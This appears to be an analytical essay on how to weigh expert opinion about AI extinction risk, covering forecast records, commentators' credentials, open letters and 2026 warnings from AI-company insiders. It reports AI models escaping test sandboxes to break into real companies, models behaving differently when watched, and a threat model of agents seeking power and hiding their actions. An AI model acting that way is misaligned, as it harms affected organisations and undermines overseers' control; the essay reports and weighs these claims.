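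The two charges apply equally to people who offer reassurance. A critic who uses them only against the worried will hear only from the unworried, whether or not the danger is real. By Goldman's reasoning about the guru, the agreement among those who are left would not be evidence that they are right.

Few people are so biased or ignorant that their views carry no information. It makes more sense to discount an opinion than to discard it, and to discount it less when it goes against the speaker's interests or concerns a step the speaker knows about.

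### Have experts predicted AI better than other people?

One way to test expertise on the speed of progress is to check past forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

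Armstrong and Sotala's often-cited comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace pointed out on the AI Impacts website that their data did not record who was an expert. They had misread a column about how people arrived at their predictions, which noted whether they had relied on expert authority. According to Grace, both men accepted the correction. Their data therefore can't show whether experts and laypeople make the same predictions. Toby Walsh's 2017 poll suggests that they don't, since AI researchers gave a median date 22 years later than readers of a news site did.

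The clustering does not depend on that column. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* cites later work by Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to say that predictions are often inaccurate and tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Such a date may appeal to people because it is near enough to be exciting but too far off to embarrass them soon. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, avoided giving one. According to David McAllester, he used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years.

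People worried about AI do not seem to have predicted systematically earlier dates than sceptics, at least in the older data. Alexander looked through Armstrong's collection of predictions in 2015 and found no such pattern. The latest date in the table was from Armstrong himself, who worked on AI risk.

Experts may still know something about timing. Old predictions failed because they were too early, and a forecaster who kept saying "in 25 years" would eventually be right. But the record gives a layperson little reason to trust one researcher's date over another's on credentials alone.

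### Should governments use the probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as "normal technology", take the sceptical argument furthest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They describe three ways to estimate a risk. Insurers can count past car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids using the record of impacts and the laws of physics. There are no past cases of extinction by AI and no accepted theory of it, which leaves only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses that look more precise than they are.

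They also argue that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating very rare events. Under the usual scoring method, a forecaster's penalty on a question is the square of the gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no catastrophe, somebody who said 5% gets a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025, and somebody who said 0.1% gets almost zero. On an ordinary question where the event happens, moving from 60% to 61% reduces the penalty by 0.0079, about three times the difference between those two forecasters. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate rare dangers fiftyfold and still have an excellent record. Waiting for more data isn't practical either, because if the true chance were 5% each time, it would take 59 separate trials to have a 95% chance of seeing even one catastrophe.

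Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such estimates, because citizens are entitled to reasons they can examine. They recommend policies that would be useful whether the risk is large or negligible.

In her defence of ESPAI for AI Impacts, Grace answers that governments have to guess anyway, though she accepts that trustworthy quantitative models would be better where they exist. Ananya Karanam of the UCL team makes a more modest case for surveys in her article for Responsible AI UK, where she writes that researchers' views were valuable for showing how the people closest to AI perceive its risks, not for their predictive power.

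The uncertainty is large enough to support Narayanan and Kapoor's position when a policy depends on the risk estimate. Suppose a rule would reduce the risk of extinction by one hundredth of its current level. If the risk is 5%, the rule saves four million of today's eight billion lives on average. If the risk is 1 in 20 million, it saves four. The "1 in X" experiment produced a gap almost that large just by changing how the question was asked, so no government should decide how much a rule may cost by multiplying a survey median by the world's population.

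Grace's point also applies to their own recommendation, however. A government that adopts only measures worth having anyway will never make a large sacrifice to prevent extinction. That is sensible if the risk is 1 in 20 million but could be a terrible mistake if it is 5%, so the government is still guessing how large the risk is.

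## How are public commentators' credentials judged?

Judging the danger from superintelligence takes several kinds of expertise, but newspapers usually describe a commentator in a word or two, such as "AI pioneer", "philosopher" or "billionaire". These labels make it easy to demand credentials only from people one disagrees with. It is fairer to ask the same four questions about everyone: what AI research they have published, what systems they have built, what they have published about the risk itself, and what they stand to gain or lose.

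Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the AI-risk group MIRI, has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that researchers keep underestimating how hard it is to build human-like intelligence. (Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her invitation to ESPAI, is a different person.) Timnit Gebru co-wrote *Gender Shades* (2018), which found that commercial face-analysis programs misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

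The first six people in the table think AI might cause human extinction. The other four doubt it or consider the subject a distraction.

| Person | Published AI research | Systems built | Published work on the risk | Financial or professional stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosophy, not technical AI | None | *Superintelligence* and many papers | Book sales; ran a donor-funded institute until 2024 |
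| Eliezer Yudkowsky | A few workshop papers on how idealised agents should decide | None in use | Essays and papers since the early 2000s; a 2025 book | Book sales; works at a donor-funded institute |
| Elon Musk | None | None himself; co-founded OpenAI and founded xAI | Interviews and posts | Owns a large share of an AI company |
| Stuart Russell | Many papers; co-wrote the standard AI textbook | Research systems, including one that detects nuclear tests | A book and many papers | Founded a donor-funded centre for safe AI |
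| Geoffrey Hinton | Founding work on neural networks | With two students, the 2012 image-recognition system that made deep learning popular | Mostly interviews | Left Google in 2023 |
| Yoshua Bengio | Founding work on deep learning; co-wrote a standard textbook | Early neural language and translation models | Many papers; chairs an international report on AI safety | Founded a donor-funded non-profit that works on safer AI |
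| Yann LeCun | Founding work on deep learning | Neural networks that read bank cheques | Mostly posts and interviews | Spent years at Meta; now heads an AI company |
| Andrew Ng | Many papers on machine learning and robotics | Self-flying helicopters; large neural networks at Google | Talks and short articles | Invests in AI companies; sits on Amazon's board |
| Melanie Mitchell | Papers on analogy and abstraction | A program that solves letter puzzles by analogy | Essays and papers that question the case for alarm | Book sales; academic post |
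| Timnit Gebru | Papers on computer vision and bias | A research system that estimated who lives in an area from street photographs | Papers on present harms and on the movement that warns of extinction | Founded a donor-funded institute that studies present harms |

The ranking depends on which column a reader trusts. If a reader counts only people who have published technical research and built systems, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk drop out, but the other seven still disagree. If published work on the risk matters most, Bostrom and Yudkowsky rank high. Musk, Ng, LeCun and Hinton rank low, even though Hinton is probably the most famous scientist worried about the risk.

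Musk does badly in the first three columns, so his warnings add little as expert testimony, though he presumably knows something about how AI companies behave. Bostrom is a different case. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, he popularised the "paperclip maximizer" in a 2003 philosophy paper. This is an imaginary AI that pursues the trivial goal of making paperclips at everyone's expense. Writing the paper required no skill at building AI, so a lack of that skill isn't a reason to dismiss it.

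The last column is hard to use because everybody has some stake. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that critics of two open letters in 2023 accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors. Musk gave them some grounds by signing a call for a six-month pause in the same month that he registered his own AI company. But critics also say that LeCun and Ng are calm because they profit from AI. A financial stake in AI doesn't explain either alarm or calm very well if it can explain both.

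Commentators can have a stake in their views that isn't financial. An essay on Schneier on Security, the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, notes that Hinton and Bengio spent years battling critics who doubted that computers could match the human mind, and suggests that they are now deeply invested in the idea that their creations have no limits. That may be true, but LeCun fought many of the same battles and isn't worried.

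### The same prize and different conclusions

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, have closely matched credentials. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects some of their statements. In February 2024, Hinton said he would tell governments that there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In March 2023, LeCun wrote that the alignment problem was "ridiculously overblown".

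Bengio has held both opinions about the risk from superintelligence. In an interview published in 2018, he said that scenarios of runaway self-improvement were "not compatible with how we build AI right now". By May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had signed a call for a pause.

A vote among the three would therefore have gone at least two to one against worrying in 2018 and two to one in favour five years later, although their rank had not changed. They won the award for their skill at making neural networks learn, and none has a comparable record of predicting how a superintelligence or a government would behave.

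Bengio told the Financial Times, "If we disagree it means we don't know," and argued that if nobody knows whether AI is dangerous, people must act to protect themselves. This argument supports taking some precautions but doesn't establish how many, because almost any subject has a qualified dissenter.

### Yudkowsky's standing

Yudkowsky left school in the eighth grade, at about 13, and never went to high school or university. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he began his career by trying to build AGI, then turned to safety when he realised that it might be deadly and very hard to control. He founded MIRI around 2000, when almost nobody else worked on the problem.

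Sources describe Eliezer Yudkowsky's credentials differently. Penguin describes him and Nate Soares as "pioneering researchers in the field" on its page for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, describes Yudkowsky as "once an artificial intelligence researcher". His technical papers are mostly mathematical work on idealised agents. One, written with Soares and others, is about how to design an AI that would not resist correction. He has no record of training large neural networks, so he counts as a working AI researcher only if the term is defined broadly.

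Alvin Goldman's test of what independent authorities think gives mixed results for Yudkowsky. Russell and Norvig's textbook discusses his proposals for designing safe AI. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders of DeepMind to their first funder, and that Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman and DeepMind's founders evidently took seriously his view that AI would be enormously important. But they went on to build the kind of systems he warns against, so their respect for him does not mean they endorse his conclusions.

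David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal who works on safety, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". He has also written that some established researchers think people on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, are at the peak of "mount stupid", where confidence is highest and knowledge lowest.

Yudkowsky's lack of a degree matters less than his admirers or critics might suppose, because more than twenty years of published work give readers something better to judge. It is harder to judge whether that work amounts to knowledge. Readers can't settle this from his credentials or his influence, because a person can found a field and know more about it than anyone else even if its main claims are wrong.

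### How reviewers treated the book

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that developers can't choose the goals their training methods produce, that a superintelligence would almost certainly want something incompatible with human survival, and that governments must therefore stop anyone from building one.

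The reviewer for The Argument, who had debated Yudkowsky for years, deliberately set his personality aside. When a book claims that everyone is going to die, the review says, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. The reviewer identified three stated premises:

- A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
- It would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect.
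- All existing plans to prevent this will fail.

The reviewer accepted the first claim. Parents can usually defeat a five-year-old's cleverest plan without much effort, and adults would be in the child's position against a superintelligence. The reviewer was unsure about the second claim both before and after reading the book, and didn't think Yudkowsky and Soares had proved the third.

The reviewer also found two premises the book relies on but barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly but has no long-term goals of its own. The other is that waiting for more evidence makes no sense. Someone who rejects either premise could accept much of the book without wanting an immediate ban. Even so, the reviewer concluded that no company should be trying to build superintelligence.

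Several other reviewers who knew the field also criticised the reasoning. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier work and complained that they hadn't fully explained some premises. The title of Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar point. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, calls the book vague and completely abstract. The reviewer had expected a clear explanation from "the founder of AI safety", so Yudkowsky's reputation seems to have hurt the book here by raising expectations.

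James Ball, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for The Spectator, objected that they often admit to stepping outside their expertise but still make "huge, confident recommendations". His example was their proposal that nuclear powers should threaten military strikes on any country that continues dangerous AI research. He thought this could start a nuclear war, and doubted that the powers would trust one another to keep to such an agreement.

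This seems a legitimate use of credentials. Readers can check an argument themselves if the authors set it out in full. But when authors ask readers to accept a judgement about nuclear deterrence largely on trust, it is reasonable to ask what the authors know about it. The same applies to a computer scientist who assures readers that governments would step in before AI became dangerous.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander recalls helping to award grants for AI safety and asking MIRI why he should fund its "loosely-organized weird people" instead of groups with Harvard graduates or Geoffrey Hinton behind them. MIRI answered that it offered "moral clarity". Moral clarity is not evidence that campaigners are right, though it may be a good reason to fund their campaign.

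### Four open letters

Open letters try to settle the question of credentials by adding them up. Four have been especially prominent.

| Letter | What the text says | Signatures | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015, Future of Life Institute | Researchers should do more to make AI reliable and beneficial | More than 8,000 in the end | Many AI researchers, including LeCun and Bengio; Musk and Hawking |
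| March 2023, Future of Life Institute | AI labs should pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | More than 1,000 at first, then tens of thousands | AI researchers, technology executives and members of the public |
| May 2023, Center for AI Safety | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | More than 350 at first | AI professors; the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; scholars from other fields |
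| October 2025, Future of Life Institute | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it | More than 700 at first, then more than 50,000 | AI pioneers, Nobel laureates, religious leaders, politicians and celebrities |

Both sides could sign the 2015 letter because its requests were so modest. It included the statement that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction. LeCun signed it alongside Musk, which shows that some sceptics also wanted safety research, but the signatures don't show how many signatories feared a catastrophe.

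The letter of March 2023 made a stronger claim, that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems nobody could understand or reliably control. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Many wanted to draw attention from regulators or the public, or to give companies an excuse to slow down. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway.

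The students emailed 143 people and heard from 37, so the proportions may be unreliable. But even a few answers like Vardi's show that a signature doesn't prove agreement with the text. Gary Marcus signed too, although in 2018 he had said he wasn't very worried about AI turning on people.

The organisers of the May statement kept it to one sentence of 22 words. In it, the signatories call on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". According to Columbia Journalism Review, they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, and someone could sign the statement with a p(doom) of 1% or 90%.

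Some signatories had doubts even about that. Two days after signing, Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He concluded that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) questioned whether the other signatories of the statement were sincere. They argued that if the company leaders among them believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. This is a good challenge to anyone who expects disaster within a year or two. But someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction over several decades could sign the statement and keep working on AI without contradiction.

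The statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition, but its supporters disagreed about whether it was a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying "experts want to ban it". On the same page Stuart Russell, an expert who signed, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities among the signatories on the first day. The signatures of Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, are evidence of how widely the concern has spread, but not of what experts think.

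### What the signatures can't show

An open letter lists the people who signed it, but not how many people the organisers asked, how many refused, or how many never heard about it. The organisers also choose whom to approach. In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute contacted hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry before publishing its letter.

Signature totals are misleading in both directions. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of the May statement. In ESPAI that autumn, about four times that number of AI researchers gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance, so counting signatures would have missed most of them.

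Sceptics have also collected signatures. *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that more than 1,300 people signed a letter in July 2023 calling AI a "force for good, not a threat to humanity". That was more than three times as many as the May statement had at first, but it doesn't show that sceptics outnumbered worried experts by three to one.

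Refusing to sign is just as ambiguous. LeCun refused to sign the March 2023 letter because he opposed slowing down research. Yudkowsky also refused, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

The lists can cause confusion. AI Impacts' page on developers' views, marked as an early draft, lists Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as signatories of the March 2023 letter. This appears to be a mistake, perhaps because both signed the statement in May.

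Open letters are better evidence for a narrower point, that some experts take the risks seriously. The Center for AI Safety says on the page for its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to publicize the growing number of experts who took the most severe risks seriously. It succeeded, and after May 2023 nobody could reasonably say that only outsiders were worried. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton and Bengio, whom it calls the two most cited computer scientists, and the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also signed, eight years after telling a reporter that he didn't think people would lose control of AI.

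### Who gets to count as an expert?

Critics also objected to the letters' effect on the wider debate. In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In an extract published by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, Nature argued that talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to compete for it and lets a "homogeneous group" of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

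The Center for AI Safety labelled each signatory of the May statement either an "AI scientist" or an "other notable figure", if only to organise its list. More than half of the first 50 names are in the first category. The center classed Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an AI scientist, but not Altman. The press release highlights three Turing Award winners, but the center put one of them, Martin Hellman, among the other notable figures because he won his award for cryptography.

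People who study AI's present harms had particular reason to feel overlooked. The March 2023 letter supported its warnings by citing a paper by Gebru and others, who replied publicly that the letter ignored harms already happening. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that "a litany of experts" had warned about real and present risks for many years before Hinton spoke up. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of academic ethicists accused technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolising the global discussion.

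*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) tries to explain how the AI safety movement's ideas became so influential. It describes overlapping groups that share moral convictions and ways of producing knowledge, and examines four of their activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. An undergraduate might read *Superintelligence* in a student group, choose a career on the advice of people in the movement, and then publish research for the same people to read. Large donations helped the movement grow, including some from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried before his company went bankrupt in 2022.

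The account gives another reason to doubt that safety specialists reached their opinions independently. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, one common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

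Describing how a belief spreads doesn't show that it is false. Most academic fields have career advice, prizes and a small number of important funders. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so their study can't show whether it is any less close-knit.

Safety researchers replied that people can care about both kinds of harm. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had said in the press release for the May statement that the world must address "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as well as the threat to human existence.

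*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) was the most detailed reply. Huw Price is a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Matthew Connelly was its director at the time. They said it was absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Leading AI scientists had raised the alarm, so Price and Connelly thought it irresponsible of *Nature* to dismiss the risk as "fearmongering" without comparable expertise on the other side.

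Price and Connelly compare the situation to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them, and seven people died. One of the rules they draw from such disasters is to listen to the experts, "insofar as you can tell who they are". The critics of the letters dispute whether that condition is met. Price and Connelly concede that the Challenger case was clearer, because its engineers had designed the system they were worried about, whereas AGI did not yet exist.

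If the complaint is about attention, the reply that people can worry about both extinction and present harms is a good one. Warnings about extinction don't seem to have distracted AI researchers much, since their answers to the UCL survey a year later were mostly about present harms. Politicians and newspapers may have been easier to distract, but the survey can't show whether they were.

A *Nature* editorial recommended that consultations on AI include researchers who study its harms and people from communities at risk of suffering them. In *Nature on AGI risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), Tyler Cowen objected that the editorial had dismissed concerns about AGI "pretty summarily, without engagement", and called this recommendation "standard lameness". He was right that the editorial did little to rebut the argument about extinction, but the recommendation was more sensible than he allowed.

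Commentators' credentials are hard to judge partly because people disagree about what AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple definition that the field includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under that definition, Gebru would be a safety researcher. They note that the definition conflicts with how people in the field tend to talk about AI safety.

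Experts on present harms also have knowledge relevant to the risk of extinction. Avoiding a catastrophe depends partly on how companies respond when someone finds a fault in their systems. Gebru and her co-author tested this on a small scale with *Gender Shades*. The three companies whose programs they examined released more accurate versions within a year, which is mildly encouraging, but it took outsiders to point out the errors, and the products were already on sale.

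## Do people at frontier AI companies see the risk differently?

At least some people at frontier AI companies are far more worried than the typical AI researcher. In September 2026 the leader of Anthropic's alignment science team put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and other people who knew OpenAI or Anthropic well also gave warnings. The views of the thousands of other employees at these companies are much less clear. They can see the strongest models before outsiders do, but many own shares in their employers, and they can't always talk about what they have seen.

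### The certainty trough

In *The Certainty Trough*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect that people trust a technology more the better they know it, so that engineers are confident and the ignorant are afraid.

His best-known case is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Engineers who worked on guidance systems knew how many assumptions lay behind each accuracy figure and had doubts. Officials who depended on the missiles but had not produced the figures were much surer. People further from the technology, who opposed the missiles or preferred another weapon, also had doubts. One of them was Barry Goldwater, a presidential candidate in 1964. According to a reading group's blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), he made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue. A graph of uncertainty against distance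 from the technology therefore has a dip in the middle, known as the "certainty trough".

The AI column in this table is only a rough analogy.

| Relation to the technology | Missiles | AI | Expected confidence in the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes it | Guidance engineers | Researchers who train frontier models | Low |
| Relies on it or promotes it | Officials in the missile programme | Sales staff, investors, business customers | High |
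| Opposes it or prefers an alternative | Supporters of bombers | AI-risk advocates; researchers who favour other methods | Low |

MacKenzie's trough suggests that people who build AI will be hesitant, but it doesn't clearly suggest that their p(doom) will be high. A researcher has a reason to worry if she doubts that her model will obey its developers, and a reason not to if she doubts that it will ever become very capable. People who build AI may well have both doubts.

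In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, for example, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in AI describes becoming "extremely concerned". The researcher works on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and had expected language models to mature into a limited and harmless technology. The researcher still thinks current algorithms are "far inferior to humans in important ways", mainly because they need so much data. The main reason for the concern is that models increasingly detect when people are watching them, so tests are less and less informative about how they would behave unobserved.

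The UCL survey is a weak test of the trough, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise as "distance lends enchantment". Most respondents worked in universities, and few of them can have trained a frontier model. The trough is also hard to test because the same person can fit more than one row. A professor who trains small models makes AI but only uses Anthropic's models, so the trough could explain either confidence or doubt on the professor's part.

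### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that more than 150 million people had viewed the post, but the figure counts views, so fewer people probably saw it.

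According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they thought a competitor would otherwise get ahead.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

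Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observed that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% median for loss of control in the 2022 ESPAI. Hubinger's is much more alarming, though, because he was talking about everyone dying by about 2036, while ESPAI's question had no time limit and included permanent disempowerment.

Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, joined its nonprofit board that same week. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he set out why he thought the danger was now acute:

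- AI may soon be able to do AI research without people. OpenAI had predicted that this could be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
- Better AI researchers would then build still better ones. Within six months, this could bring more progress in algorithms than the field had made in almost a decade.
- Developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they are doing.
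- If developers build a superintelligence without much better alignment, people will permanently lose control of it, and "most people could die".

Christiano wrote this as he joined the board, and cited public evidence, so the argument does not seem to depend on secrets from OpenAI. Readers can assess it as they would an outsider's. The third step has the most direct support from recent events, while the second is a forecast of something that has never happened.

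The estimates from Christiano and others refer to different outcomes and periods.

| Person | Date | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% in ten years |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | About 10% in the next year |
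| Geoffrey Hinton | February 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | 10% in 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | April 2024 | "The existential threat" | More than 50%, no period given |

The November figure comes from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano's one-year estimate apparently more than doubled in ten weeks. He may have learned something on the board, but he also warned in September that his numbers were subjective and not stable. The two figures may also assume different things. The September estimate was "all-things-considered", whereas in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) he said that if nobody slowed down, there was a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

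Chivers reported that leading AI pioneers had backed Coxon's warning. Hinton's position was already well known. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes both of Hinton's estimates in the table, which differ at least fivefold although he gave them about two months apart. Hinton is no longer an insider, since he left Google in 2023.

### LeCun and the security experts

Yann LeCun told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He also had "zero concerns" about a July 2026 incident that had alarmed many people at the companies. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes,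 the closed environments in which companies test software, and says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, described such incidents in almost the opposite way. He wrote that models from several developers had broken into real companies "even though no one asked them to do this". Each description is partly right, because OpenAI had asked its models to complete a hacking test but had not asked them to attack Hugging Face.

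Anthropic's explanation of similar incidents changed over the summer. In July, according to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems in three tests. It mainly blamed its own operations, because it had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

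Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security incidents, and that better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. This is good advice, and Dinaburg did not claim it would solve alignment, which he thought looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring, saying that if 10,000 agents worked together, they would at a certain point "figure out a way".

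LeCun and the worried insiders agree on most of the facts about these incidents. A better sandbox would have stopped the break-in but left the models just as willing to break out, which matters if future models can escape from any sandbox people build. The incidents may have been "totally preventable", as LeCun says, but that does not show that later ones will be.

### What can a few speakers show about thousands of staff?

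Hubinger and Marks offered two kinds of evidence, their own opinions and descriptions of what their colleagues believe. Hubinger wrote "we", and Marks wrote that "AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction", although he was posting in a personal capacity.

Their descriptions deserve some weight, because they talk to their colleagues every day and other employees could have contradicted them in public. But both lead safety teams, and most people know their own team's opinions much better than those of other departments. "Could cause extinction" is also a weak claim, since someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can agree with it.

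Coxon's account suggests that the companies differ. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks well, but staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, his statement about what "the people building AI" believe fits Anthropic better than OpenAI.

Marks added that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they were. This would matter if senior people were worried because they knew more. But Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so its earliest employees, many of whom are now senior, may have joined because they were already worried. Marks gave no figures, and the pattern might not hold at other companies.

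A larger group, of more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Nolan, they included senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The signers are too numerous to dismiss as a few eccentrics, but an open letter can't show how common the fear of a catastrophe is.

Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August 2026, before Coxon resigned, and published the results on 16 October as *The AI expectations gap*. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve.

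Neither of those results is about danger. Someone who expects Nobel-level AI by 2030 might look forward to new medicines, fear extinction, or do both. Hubinger would presumably be among the 91%, but a colleague who thinks his estimate absurd might be too. Comparing Anthropic's staff with the public also doesn't show how they differ from other AI researchers. They could be more worried than academics even if both groups expected powerful AI at the same time, or less worried even though they expect it sooner.

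Anthropic (2026) also surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears in November and December 2025, and published the results in June. The most common fears were job loss (64%) and "cognitive dependency", or relying on AI to think (56%). As in the UCL survey, extinction was not among the most common fears.

To find out whether insiders are more worried, someone could ask the whole staff of a frontier company ESPAI's extinction questions and report the answers by type of job. ESPAI is a poor substitute because it covers only people who publish their work, and many of the people who train frontier models do not publish.

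### Is talk of extinction good for business?

Many critics saw the September warnings as advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their products could end humanity are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) also thinks the warnings can promote the technology by making it seem extraordinarily powerful.

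The companies certainly had a commercial interest. Nolan wrote in September that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI reportedly hoped for more than $1 trillion.

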